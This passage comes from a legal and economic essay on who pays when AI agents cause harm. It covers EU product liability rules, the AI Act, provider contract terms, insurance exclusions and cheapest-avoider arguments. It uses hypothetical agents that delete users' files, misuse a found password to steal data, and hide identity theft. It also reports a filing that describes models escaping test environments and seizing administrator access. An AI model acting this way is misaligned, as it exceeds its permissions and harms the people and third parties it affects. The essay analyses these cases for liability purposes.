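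The manufacturers are probably right that liability still requires a defect. But the recital makes it very hard to argue that an agent was safe because nobody expected what it did. The borrower with the deleted photos would have little trouble showing a defect, since anyone would expect an agent fetching a payslip to leave the other files alone.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The directive removes that defense where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. If a vendor's agent works well for a year, then starts deleting files after the vendor switches it to a newer model, the vendor cannot use the year without problems as a defense. The newer model's provider is in a similar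 position if it continues to run and update the model itself. However, releasing a safer version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

### Evidence the companies hold

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the borrower in this example knows only that the photos disappeared after the agent logged in. Under the directive, a borrower who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The vendor might have to disclose the agent's logs, its permissions and the results of file-deletion tests. The court can also require the vendor to organize this material so the borrower can understand it. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them.

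The directive's disclosure duty would be a bigger change in Europe than in the US, where litigants already have broad rights to each other's documents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty exceeds what Belgian procedure required. The court can also order the borrower to disclose evidence that the vendor needs for its defense. But the duty does not reach companies outside the lawsuit, so a borrower who sues only the vendor must rely on national rules to get records from the model provider, which is a reason to sue both.

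The court must presume a defect in any of these situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

An agent that deletes pictures while fetching a payslip looks like an obvious malfunction. If so, the borrower has to prove only that the agent deleted them, which should be recorded in the log. A vendor that kept no log cannot disclose one, but if the law required the product to keep a log, its absence supports a presumption of defect. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

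A broader presumption applies when the claimant has received the evidence but technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the case. The court then presumes the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, so this standard is easier to meet. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity, and the claimant can show the difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. This could help a patient who received a wrong dose when experts cannot agree on why the agent chose that dose.

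The vendor can still rebut the presumption, for example with a log showing that the borrower's own backup program deleted the pictures.

### Who pays and who can recover

If the vendor and the model provider are both liable, a borrower can recover full compensation from either. Suppose the agent deletes the photos of 500 borrowers and each pays €900 to restore them, a total of €450,000. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the borrowers can recover the whole sum from the provider, but only if the model was also defective. If the fault lay entirely in the permissions the vendor had set, they may recover nothing unless their country has a compensation scheme that applies.

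The vendor cannot reduce its liability to the borrowers by showing that the lender's careless instructions contributed to the deletion. A court can reduce an award only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible. No contract can limit what the borrowers may recover under the directive.

A company that has paid compensation can seek reimbursement from the other liable companies under national law. The directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to seek reimbursement from that company. The major model providers are too big to qualify, so this rule is more likely to help a small firm that supplies a component such as the agent's speech recognition. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and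 no more than ten years from when the product reached the market. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defense, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is the closest the directive comes to excusing unforeseen conduct. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a vendor cannot defend itself by showing that it had not read the research.

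The defense looks weak for most agents built on language models. By late 2026, after the PocketOS deletion, a vendor could hardly claim that the risk of agents deleting files was undiscoverable. The defense concerns whether the defect was discoverable, not whether anyone could have predicted the particular deletion, and unrestricted permission to delete is easy to discover. The relevant period also includes the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a provider that still runs a model in 2028 may have to keep up with what researchers have learned since its release. The defense could still cover a new kind of failure that no test available at the time would have revealed.

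Member states must adopt most of the directive's rules exactly, but they have some freedom over this defense. A state can keep an existing law that denies it, or deny it for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies that. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A provider might therefore owe compensation for an undiscoverable defect in Finland but not in Germany.

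The presumptions may also vary by country. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than the directive's "excessive difficulties". The directive does not clearly permit this, so courts may have to decide whether it does.

All 27 states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many looked likely to be late. In Reed Smith's count from late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along, and seven more had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some of the twelve have since moved forward. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the new law on November 19, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), but the proposed start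 date is January 1, 2027, about three weeks after the deadline.

Delay in passing national law matters because people generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If Spain has not passed its new law when an agent deletes someone's photos there, a Spanish court would have to apply existing national law, reading it as consistently with the directive as its wording allows. The claimant might then be unable to rely on the new presumptions and be left with a difficult claim against the state for its delay.

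### How the AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act regulates AI before anything goes wrong, with separate duties for model providers, providers of finished systems, and deployers. The table draws on Gardhouse and colleagues and on Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*.

| Role under the Act | In the lender's case | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model provider | Inform companies that build on the model; for the most capable models, assess and reduce large-scale risks |
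| System provider | The platform vendor | For high-risk systems, manage risks and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness |
| Deployer | The lender | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system |

Most duties on vendors and deployers apply only if the system is "high-risk". An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is on the Act's high-risk list, but one that only sells loans probably is not. If the lender started using its sales agent to screen applicants, the lender could become the system's provider. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under a 2026 amendment, the original provider would then have to tell the lender about the system's known failures and give it technical access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The same package of amendments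 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Act does not create a general right to damages, so a victim has to use a breach to support another claim. In a claim against the vendor or the model provider under the product liability directive, the breach of a mandatory safety rule can lead the court to presume a defect if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. That condition could be a problem in a claim against the model provider, whose duties for the most capable models concern risks to society at large rather than damage to one borrower's photos.

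A claimant suing a deployer that is not also a manufacturer has to use national law. In Germany, for instance, a company that breaks a law intended to protect others can owe damages to the people it harms. A claimant could argue that a deployer of a high-risk system did this by ignoring its duty to provide human oversight, though courts have yet to settle which of the Act's duties qualify. The lender's sales agent probably falls outside those duties, so its victims would have to show ordinary carelessness.

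### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such fault-based claims easier. It would have applied to claims by companies as well as individuals, and to any harm that national law compensates, so the firm in act D could have used it.

The proposal contained two presumptions, one about fault and one about causation. If a provider or deployer of a high-risk system disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. Once a claimant had established fault, the court could presume that the fault led to the AI's output if that was reasonably likely, but the claimant still had to prove that the output caused the harm. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption about causation would apply only if the court found the link between fault and output excessively difficult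 to prove.

Suppose that in act D the vendor's manual told customers to supervise the agent's browsing and the lender never did. If a court decides that this was careless, the firm must ordinarily also prove that supervision would have prevented the theft. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed this, and the lender would have had to show that the agent would have used the password anyway. But the firm would still have had to prove the carelessness, because the presumption of fault did not cover agents outside the high-risk category. If everyone had taken reasonable care, the proposal would not have helped the firm.

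The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave the European Parliament a more practical reason. He said that the Commission had supported the directive, but that national governments were very reluctant and nobody expected an agreement soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already cover some aspects of liability.

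Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, argued in the same debate that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who runs the Commission's technology policy, had also defended the Act as sufficient for autonomous agents. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in Parliament, disagrees, pointing out that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. This is a good answer to Kokalari, because a regulator's fine would not compensate the firm in act D. The argument about timing is stronger, because a law that national governments would not pass could not have compensated anyone.

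Supporters of new rules want different things. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, wants to bring back the directive that was proposed in 2022 and later withdrawn. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compares AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and wants AI companies to be liable as other manufacturers are. The new product liability directive already does much of that for people who are injured or lose property. But van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. The new directive is little use there, because it exempts a manufacturer that has not put its product on the market or into service. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it for the July break-in anyway, because companies cannot. The 2022 proposal would have let a company in that position claim, but only after showing that the AI developer was at fault.

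## How contracts and insurance move the loss

The 2,000 people whom the lender's agent kept phoning in act A never signed a contract with any of the companies, so the contracts between the companies can't reduce their legal rights. They can collect their $2 million from any company liable to them under the TCPA. The contracts determine how much of that money the company can recover from the others.

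The lender buys the agent on the vendor's terms, and the vendor buys access to the model on the provider's terms. The lender usually has no contract with the provider, though it would if it brought its own model to the vendor's platform.

### What model providers promise

An indemnity commits one company to cover another's losses from specified claims. Model providers offer indemnities, but mainly for intellectual property. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends customers against claims that their paid use of its models, or the output, infringes copyright or similar rights. OpenAI offers much the same protection in its *Service terms* (2026). Google, Microsoft and IBM had announced theirs by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. These indemnities would not cover the lender's four unwanted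 acts, because none of them involves a copyright claim.

Beyond intellectual property, customers get little. The table compares Anthropic's terms with the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation |
| Claims the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
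| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its inputs and data, or to use that breaks the usage policy | Those related to its applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
| Cap on each side's other liability | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The same |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct |

OpenAI has since updated its agreement. The current version took effect on January 1, 2026, and still limits a customer's recovery to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to the summary in *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

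A vendor can sue on OpenAI's promise about documentation only if the documentation contained a specific statement that turned out to be false. It is unlikely to include a statement that the model obeys every instruction. Even this promise is unusual. In figures dated March 2025, TermScout, a company that rates contracts, found that 17% of AI contracts included one, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property. Those figures cover AI vendors in general, so calling platforms may differ.

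The caps apply to both sides, but they favor the provider. Indemnities fall outside the caps, and the provider's unlimited indemnity covers copyright claims, while the vendor's covers the claims that a calling agent is most likely to cause.

Suppose someone who was called in act A sues the provider, as William Lowry sued OpenAI over marketing texts. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, the vendor would have to cover the claim, because the calling agent is one of its applications. Anthropic's wording is narrower, but a prompt counts as an input, so a lawyer could connect almost any call to a prompt. The vendor could point out that Anthropic's terms remove the indemnity to the extent that the claim arises from the protected company's own violation of law, which is what a person suing Anthropic under the TCPA alleges. If a court decided that Anthropic had itself made an unlawful call, Anthropic might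 have to bear that loss.

### How a usage rule turns an accident into a breach

Anthropic requires customers to obey the laws that apply to their use of its models. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids use that breaks the law or violates other people's rights. Neither rule is limited to deliberate violations. In act A, nobody chose to ignore the refusals, but the calls were still unlawful, so the vendor may have broken its contract without knowing it. Under the OpenAI agreement, a breach of this rule exposes the customer to claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, which the agreement otherwise excludes.

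Some contract terms go further than telephone law. OpenAI's current terms require customers who use Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, to disclose clearly that the speech is AI-generated and to impose the same rule on their own users. The FCC's existing rules don't specifically require that disclosure. But the person called normally can't enforce the contract, so a missing disclosure is mainly a matter between the companies.

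An instruction in a manual can have the same effect if the contract makes the manual binding. OpenAI's terms do this by requiring customers to use its API as the documentation describes. ElevenLabs instructs customers to make their calling campaigns comply with the law, but this would shift a loss in this way only if its contract made the instruction binding too. Otherwise, the instruction is closer to a warning, which might still help ElevenLabs defend against a negligence claim.

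### Whether the terms push liability onto smaller companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thinks these contracts are unfair. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it accuses developers of using them to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. The institute's model legislation, which covers only catastrophes, would void contracts that force others to indemnify a leading developer.

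The providers hold that whoever deploys an agent controls what it does. OpenAI states this most directly in its terms for "dots" and its other agent features, which ConductAtlas dates to September 30, 2026. Under these terms, the user is responsible for an agent's actions and for overseeing it because the user decides what access, authority and instructions it gets. The terms may not apply to a calling agent that a vendor builds through the API, but the 2025 agreement has a similar effect because it makes the vendor cover claims over its applications.

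This is a good answer for act C, because the unrestricted dialer didn't come from the model or its provider, and the vendor could have limited it to the lender's list. It is weaker if training left the model with a tendency to use any password it finds. The vendor can work around that flaw by limiting the agent's tools, but it can't repair the model and may not learn of the flaw until something goes wrong.

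One of Anthropic's clauses makes customers responsible for evaluating whether output is suitable, with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it. Customers can do this with a drafted letter, but the clause fits calling agents particularly badly because a voice agent has to reply almost immediately, so nobody can review each sentence before the borrower hears it.

The Institute's complaint is strongest for small vendors, which probably have to accept the standard terms. A large bank may be able to negotiate better ones.

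### Following $2 million down the chain

Suppose the lender pays the people in act A their $2 million. The vendor's contract indemnifies the lender for unlawful calls, which is better than an indemnity limited to intellectual property, but caps the indemnity at a year's fees, or $120,000. Under its own contract with the model provider, the vendor can recover at most $30,000 over this agent.

If the vendor and the provider both pay up to their limits, the lender recovers $120,000 and bears the remaining $1.88 million, or 94% of the total loss. The provider's $30,000 goes to the vendor, which reduces the vendor's loss to $90,000 and leaves the lender's unchanged.

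The lender may well bear more than $1.88 million of the loss. If the refusals reached the lender's own records and it failed to update the call list, the vendor could dispute that it owes any indemnity. The vendor would also have trouble collecting its $30,000 from the provider. That cap is only a maximum, so the vendor still has to show that the provider broke a promise or was careless, and a provider that sells its model "as is" has promised very little. The provider could add that a vendor's payment to its own customer is an indirect loss, which the terms exclude. If a judge found the violations "knowing" and tripled the damages to $6 million, the caps would not change and the lender would lose at least $5.88 million.

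The result changes if the lender can't pay or the vendor's liability cap doesn't apply. The table assumes that an insolvent lender has no other assets or creditors, and that the vendor and the provider can pay what they owe.

| Situation | Lender pays | Vendor pays | Provider pays | People called go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender is solvent and both caps hold | $1.88 million | $90,000 | $30,000 | Nothing |
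| The lender is insolvent and was the only caller | Nothing | $90,000 | $30,000 | $1.88 million |
| The lender is insolvent and the vendor was also a caller | Nothing | $1.97 million | $30,000 | Nothing |
| The lender is solvent but a court refuses to enforce the vendor's cap | Nothing | $1.97 million | $30,000 | Nothing |

Whether the vendor also counts as a caller matters much more if the lender is insolvent. The vendor's cap limits only what it owes the lender. If the people called can sue the vendor directly, it owes them the full $2 million and is unlikely to recover any of it from the lender. If they can't, they depend on the lender's remaining assets and may not get even the $120,000, because other creditors could claim a share of it and some indemnities require payment only after the protected company has itself paid.

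Courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, so the vendor's cap would probably hold if the fault in its filter was an honest mistake. But in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury, though it can limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. If the vendor's managers knew that the filter was losing refusals and assured the lender that it worked, the lender would have a serious argument against the vendor's cap. The provider's cap would still probably hold, because the provider had no part in the deception.

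The vendor can reasonably defend caps in general. It may use the same filter for all its customers, so one flaw can produce many claims at once. Without caps, the vendor would face $22 million in claims if ten other lenders also lost $2 million each in the same way. It could not accept that risk for $120,000 a year per customer unless it had large reserves or could buy insurance.

### What ordinary insurance leaves out

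Insurance could move the $2 million loss to a company outside the chain, but the lender's usual policies probably exclude such losses. Most businesses have general liability insurance, which covers injury, property damage and some other wrongs, including certain invasions of privacy. Some courts have applied the privacy coverage to TCPA claims. In *Valley Forge v. Swiderski Electronics* (2006), the Illinois Supreme Court required insurers to defend a company accused of sending junk faxes. The standard US policy now excludes claims over messages that break the TCPA or similar laws. The exclusion depends on which law the claimant invokes, so it doesn't matter that an AI agent made the calls or that nobody intended them.

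Other kinds of policy often have similar gaps. A basketball fan sued the Los Angeles Lakers over an automated text, and the team claimed on its directors and officers policy, which excluded invasions of privacy. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit decided that the exclusion applied, even though the fan had sued only under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

Exclusions specific to AI are newer. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes template policies that many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses on generative AI. An insurer can add them to a general liability policy to exclude claims arising from generative AI, or only those claims that involve privacy, advertising and similar wrongs. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover managers' decisions and professional mistakes.

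Verisk's clauses make little difference to acts A and C, because the TCPA exclusion already rules out coverage for them. They matter more for physical damage. If a maintenance company's agent switched off a tenant's refrigeration and spoiled a warehouse of food, general liability insurance might normally pay. With the broader AI clause, the maintenance company could have to pay for the loss itself.

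Act B is more likely to fall under professional liability insurance, which covers money that others lose through a company's mistakes. An exclusion like Berkley's could remove that cover even if a person made the mistake. For example, if the agent quoted 7% because an employee had left an old rate sheet in the prompt, the insurer could still argue that the claim arose from the use of AI.

For act D, the firm that lost its data may be better insured than the lender, since cyber insurance is mainly designed for victims of an intrusion. But if the firm's insurer pays, it can normally take over the firm's negligence claim and sue the lender, the vendor or the model provider.

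### Policies written for AI agents

Insurers normally set prices using years of past claims, but AI agents have almost no such history, and their use can grow quickly. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by Li in an actuaries' magazine, gives the example of the open-source agent now called OpenClaw, which can read email, run commands on a computer and send messages through WhatsApp. It became popular among programmers in late January 2026, and by March more than 260,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

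Some insurers use testing to make up for the missing history. Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered AI liability cover through the Lloyd's of London market since 2025. It assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than expected and causes a loss. If an agent recognizes 98% of refusals in the assessment but only 90% after the vendor switches to a new model, such a policy could cover the resulting claims. It might not cover act A if the filter had been dropping the same refusals since the day of the assessment, because the agent's performance would not have declined.

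Another approach is to certify the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a standard, AIUC-1, that combines checks on a company's safeguards with tests designed to make its agents misbehave. In early 2026 ElevenLabs announced insurance for its voice agents based on certification under that standard.

A lender should read such a policy closely before relying on it, because cover for an agent's "errors" may still exclude TCPA damages, the most predictable large loss from an agent that makes calls. The lender should also check who holds the policy. If only the vendor is insured, the insurer pays what the vendor owes, which the vendor's liability cap could limit to $120,000.

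### What Anthropic told investors

US companies must describe the risks to their business before selling shares to the public, so Anthropic's prospectus includes the company's view of its own contracts and insurance. The company acknowledges that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It also considers the law unsettled on whether an agent's act can bind the business that deployed it, the question raised by the invented rate in act B.

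Anthropic could face claims from both customers and users over rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the public version of the IPO filing, from October 26, lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure to warn as possible grounds. The filing also warns that the law has not settled whether AI systems are products or services.

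Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't told, and lawyers tend to include everything they can think of, so these warnings are not predictions. Anthropic's risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A claimant could not use the sentence about caps to prove that a particular cap is invalid.

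The incidents in the filing are better evidence because they happened. An error during testing with an outside partner left the internet connected, and four of Anthropic's models got out of test environments and reached real computer systems. Almazora describes a case where an early version of a model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to take administrator control of another party's system, and viewed one person's personal data. The case is very close to act D and adds to the evidence that such conduct is foreseeable.

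Free Press Journal reports that in September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" by themselves and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's terms largely leave that risk with the customer, at least between Anthropic and that customer.

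The prospectus also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities and that its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The lender's $2 million is far smaller. Plenty of insurers could afford it, but the difficulty is finding one whose policy doesn't exclude it.

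## Which party should bear the cost

Contracts and insurance can shift a loss only after the law has assigned it to someone. Much of the debate about who should bear it borrows from the economics of accidents, in which a good rule keeps down the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compared liability rules on that basis, deliberately leaving out fairness, legal costs and people's dislike of risk.

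Under Judge Hand's formula, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The "cheapest avoider" argument puts liability on whichever company can prevent the harm for the least money. This works well when only one company can take useful precautions, but less well for an AI agent, because the deployer and the model provider often both can.

### Two precautions against act A

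If we count each unwanted call as $500 of harm for illustration, act A's 4,000 calls did $2 million of harm. For simplicity, we leave out the vendor and assume the lender can run its own filter, which reads each day's transcripts and removes anyone who seems to have refused. The filter costs $100,000 and prevents 70% of the harm. The provider can also adjust the model to recognize refusals better, which costs $50,000 per deployer and halves whatever harm remains.

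| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Provider's fix alone | $50,000 | $1 million | $1.05 million |
| Lender's filter alone | $100,000 | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Both | $150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |

If a court had to hold only one company liable, it would choose the lender, because the filter alone leads to a lower total cost than the fix alone. But that total is still $250,000 higher than with both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

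The cheapest avoider can also change with the value a court puts on an unwanted call. If each call does only $50 of harm rather than $500, the total harm is $200,000 and the best choice is the fix alone, at $150,000. The filter alone would come to $160,000 and both together to $180,000.

### Which rules lead to both precautions

Suppose both companies can pay, know these numbers and cannot bargain with each other.

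| Rule | Filter? | Fix? | Total cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lender is liable | Yes | No | $700,000 | The lender |
| Only the provider is liable | No | Yes | $1.05 million | The provider |
| Each pays half of any harm | Yes | Yes | $450,000 | Both companies |
| Each is liable only if careless | Yes | Yes | $450,000 | The people called |
| The lender is always liable, the provider only if careless | Yes | Yes | $450,000 | The lender |

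Once the filter is running, the fix prevents a further $300,000 of harm. Under the even split, the provider saves half of that, $150,000, so it has good reason to spend $50,000 on the fix. Both companies have enough reason to act as long as the provider bears between about 17% and 86% of the cost, so a jury could be well off the ideal percentage without doing much damage. It is also not clear that juries simply charge the richest company. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors and AI, cites earlier research by Hans that found no support for that explanation of verdicts against corporations.

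A negligence rule leads to the same precautions only if the court can tell that a fix existed and was worth its price. A provider has little reason to pay for a fix if it expects claimants never to find out about it.

A negligence rule also leaves the remaining $300,000 of harm with the people called, or $3 for each of the month's 100,000 calls. If the average call earns the lender $2, a careful lender will keep calling even though the calls do more harm than they earn. A lender that had to pay for all the harm would stop or find a better agent. This is the standard economic argument for strict liability, which affects how much of an activity people do as well as how carefully they do it.

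### When contracts would do the job anyway

If only the lender is liable, it still faces $600,000 of harm after buying the filter. The provider's fix would save the lender $300,000 and cost the provider $50,000, so both gain if the lender pays the provider any amount in between to make the fix. If only the provider is liable, it could refuse to serve lenders that have no filter, or offer them a discount for installing one. Either way, the companies end up with both precautions, and the choice of rule mainly affects who pays. The economist Ronald Coase made this point about bargaining in general.

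For such a deal to work, it has to pass through the vendor's separate contracts with the lender and the provider, and the lender has to be able to tell whether it got the fix. The provider also needs a reason to keep its promise. If its liability is capped at $30,000, as in the earlier example of the contracts behind act A, it could save $50,000 by skipping the fix and owe at most the cap. The vendor would need to raise the cap or withhold payment until a test showed that the fix worked.

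A real change to a model may also improve it for everyone. Each customer could then wait for another to pay, and nobody would.

The people who receive the calls cannot negotiate with a lender they have never heard of, so bargaining does not help them unless the law first makes some company liable to them.

### The case for the deployer

The lender chose to replace salespeople with software and keeps the profit. Schneier argues that a company should not be able to honor its AI's statements only when that suits it. The lender also knows things the provider cannot, such as whom the agent calls and which systems it can reach. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, takes this argument furthest. According to Ramakrishnan, Ng thinks only specific applications should give rise to liability, not the underlying models.

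Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for model developers indefensible, but gives an example that supports holding the deployer responsible in some cases. A developer licenses its model to a university, which carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. If the developer had to pay for the resulting misdiagnoses, it might stop licensing models for such useful work.

Economic research also gives this position some support. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2003) found that if a product's users can afford to pay for the harm they cause to others, making them alone liable is best for society. A buyer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to pay more for a safer product, so the manufacturer has a reason to make one.

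That reasoning assumes the buyer can recognize a safer product, but a lender comparing language models mostly can't. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that companies with formal responsibility for an agent may lack the technical means to monitor or override it. The case for deployer liability is therefore strongest for failures the lender can see and stop, and act A fits that description much better than act D.

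### The case for the provider

The classic argument for holding the maker liable comes from *Escola v. Coca Cola* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wanted responsibility to fall "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards", according to *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate some dangers that the public cannot.

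*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies the cheapest-avoider argument to AI agents. Developers control the design, training data and safety measures, while users typically lack the expertise and have little control. Haykel suggests that placing more of the liability on developers may therefore be the most efficient rule, even if it raises their costs. Such a rule could presume the developer liable if the agent departed from published reliability methods or the industry's best practices, unless the developer proves otherwise.

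A provider can also spread a loss over many more calls. About 80 million Retell calls a month run on OpenAI's models, so the $1 million loss in act D comes to about a tenth of a cent per call when spread over a year of them, compared with 83 cents per call over the lender's own 1.2 million calls a year.

The comparison with users fits some cases better than others. One of Haykel's examples is a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission, and a person shopping for groceries is badly placed to prevent that. A lender that writes the agent's instructions and has staff to review transcripts is better able to prevent harm, and in the numerical example it can do so at lower cost.

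Polinsky and Shavell (2010) object more broadly to manufacturers' liability because the legal system is an expensive way to compensate people. On average, it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses to get a dollar to the victim of a product accident. They doubt that product liability is worth this expense for products where regulation and market pressure are already strong. But they are writing about harm to a manufacturer's customers, who can take their business elsewhere. The strangers in act C and the firm in act D never chose the agent, so market pressure protects them much less.

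### Strict liability for the most dangerous systems

Law professor Gabriel Weil has made the best-known case for strict liability for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing powerful systems that nobody fully understands to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which already carry strict liability.

Weil objects to negligence because courts ask narrow questions. If someone hits a pedestrian with an SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or should have made the trip. Weil expects the same in AI cases. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably win, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might not hold.

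*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) gives the example of an agent whose user asks it to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities with fake emails and hides the evidence, so even a careful user would neither prevent nor detect it. To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. Weil would make the developer pay if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct. Act D is similar, except that the lender and the vendor might well have foreseen trouble from an unrestricted browser, in which case liability would stay with them.

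Ramakrishnan replies that a developer captures only part of the benefit its model creates, so it will hold back useful features if it must pay for all the harm. For example, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses might train its model to refuse far too many ordinary questions. Shavell and Weil have both suggested subsidizing the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to suppress each risky answer, which seems right. A subsidy precise enough to avoid this would be very hard to design.

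Ramakrishnan also thinks Weil underrates negligence, because a court can decide that releasing a product at all was careless. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. The disagreement is partly about how judges will rule, and there is little evidence yet. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

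### Existing law without special rules for AI

Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that the law should focus on the harm, whatever tool caused it. The paper was published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. A job applicant rejected because of race suffers equally whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. Special penalties for using AI, Lyons says, would discourage companies from adopting systems that might be fairer than people and are easier to test and correct. Lyons prefers Utah's approach, under which businesses must disclose their use of generative AI and cannot defend against a consumer protection claim by blaming the AI.

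In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier is more sceptical of the courts. He thinks it is too early to rely heavily on liability suits while norms are still forming, because judges without technical expertise could steer AI development in unintended ways.

Existing law doesn't quite treat people and machines alike, though the principle is attractive. In act D, if a court regarded the agent as a tool, the firm would usually have to prove that the lender was careless. It wouldn't have to prove this if a human employee had done the same thing on the job. Existing law could therefore reward the lender for replacing its staff with agents.

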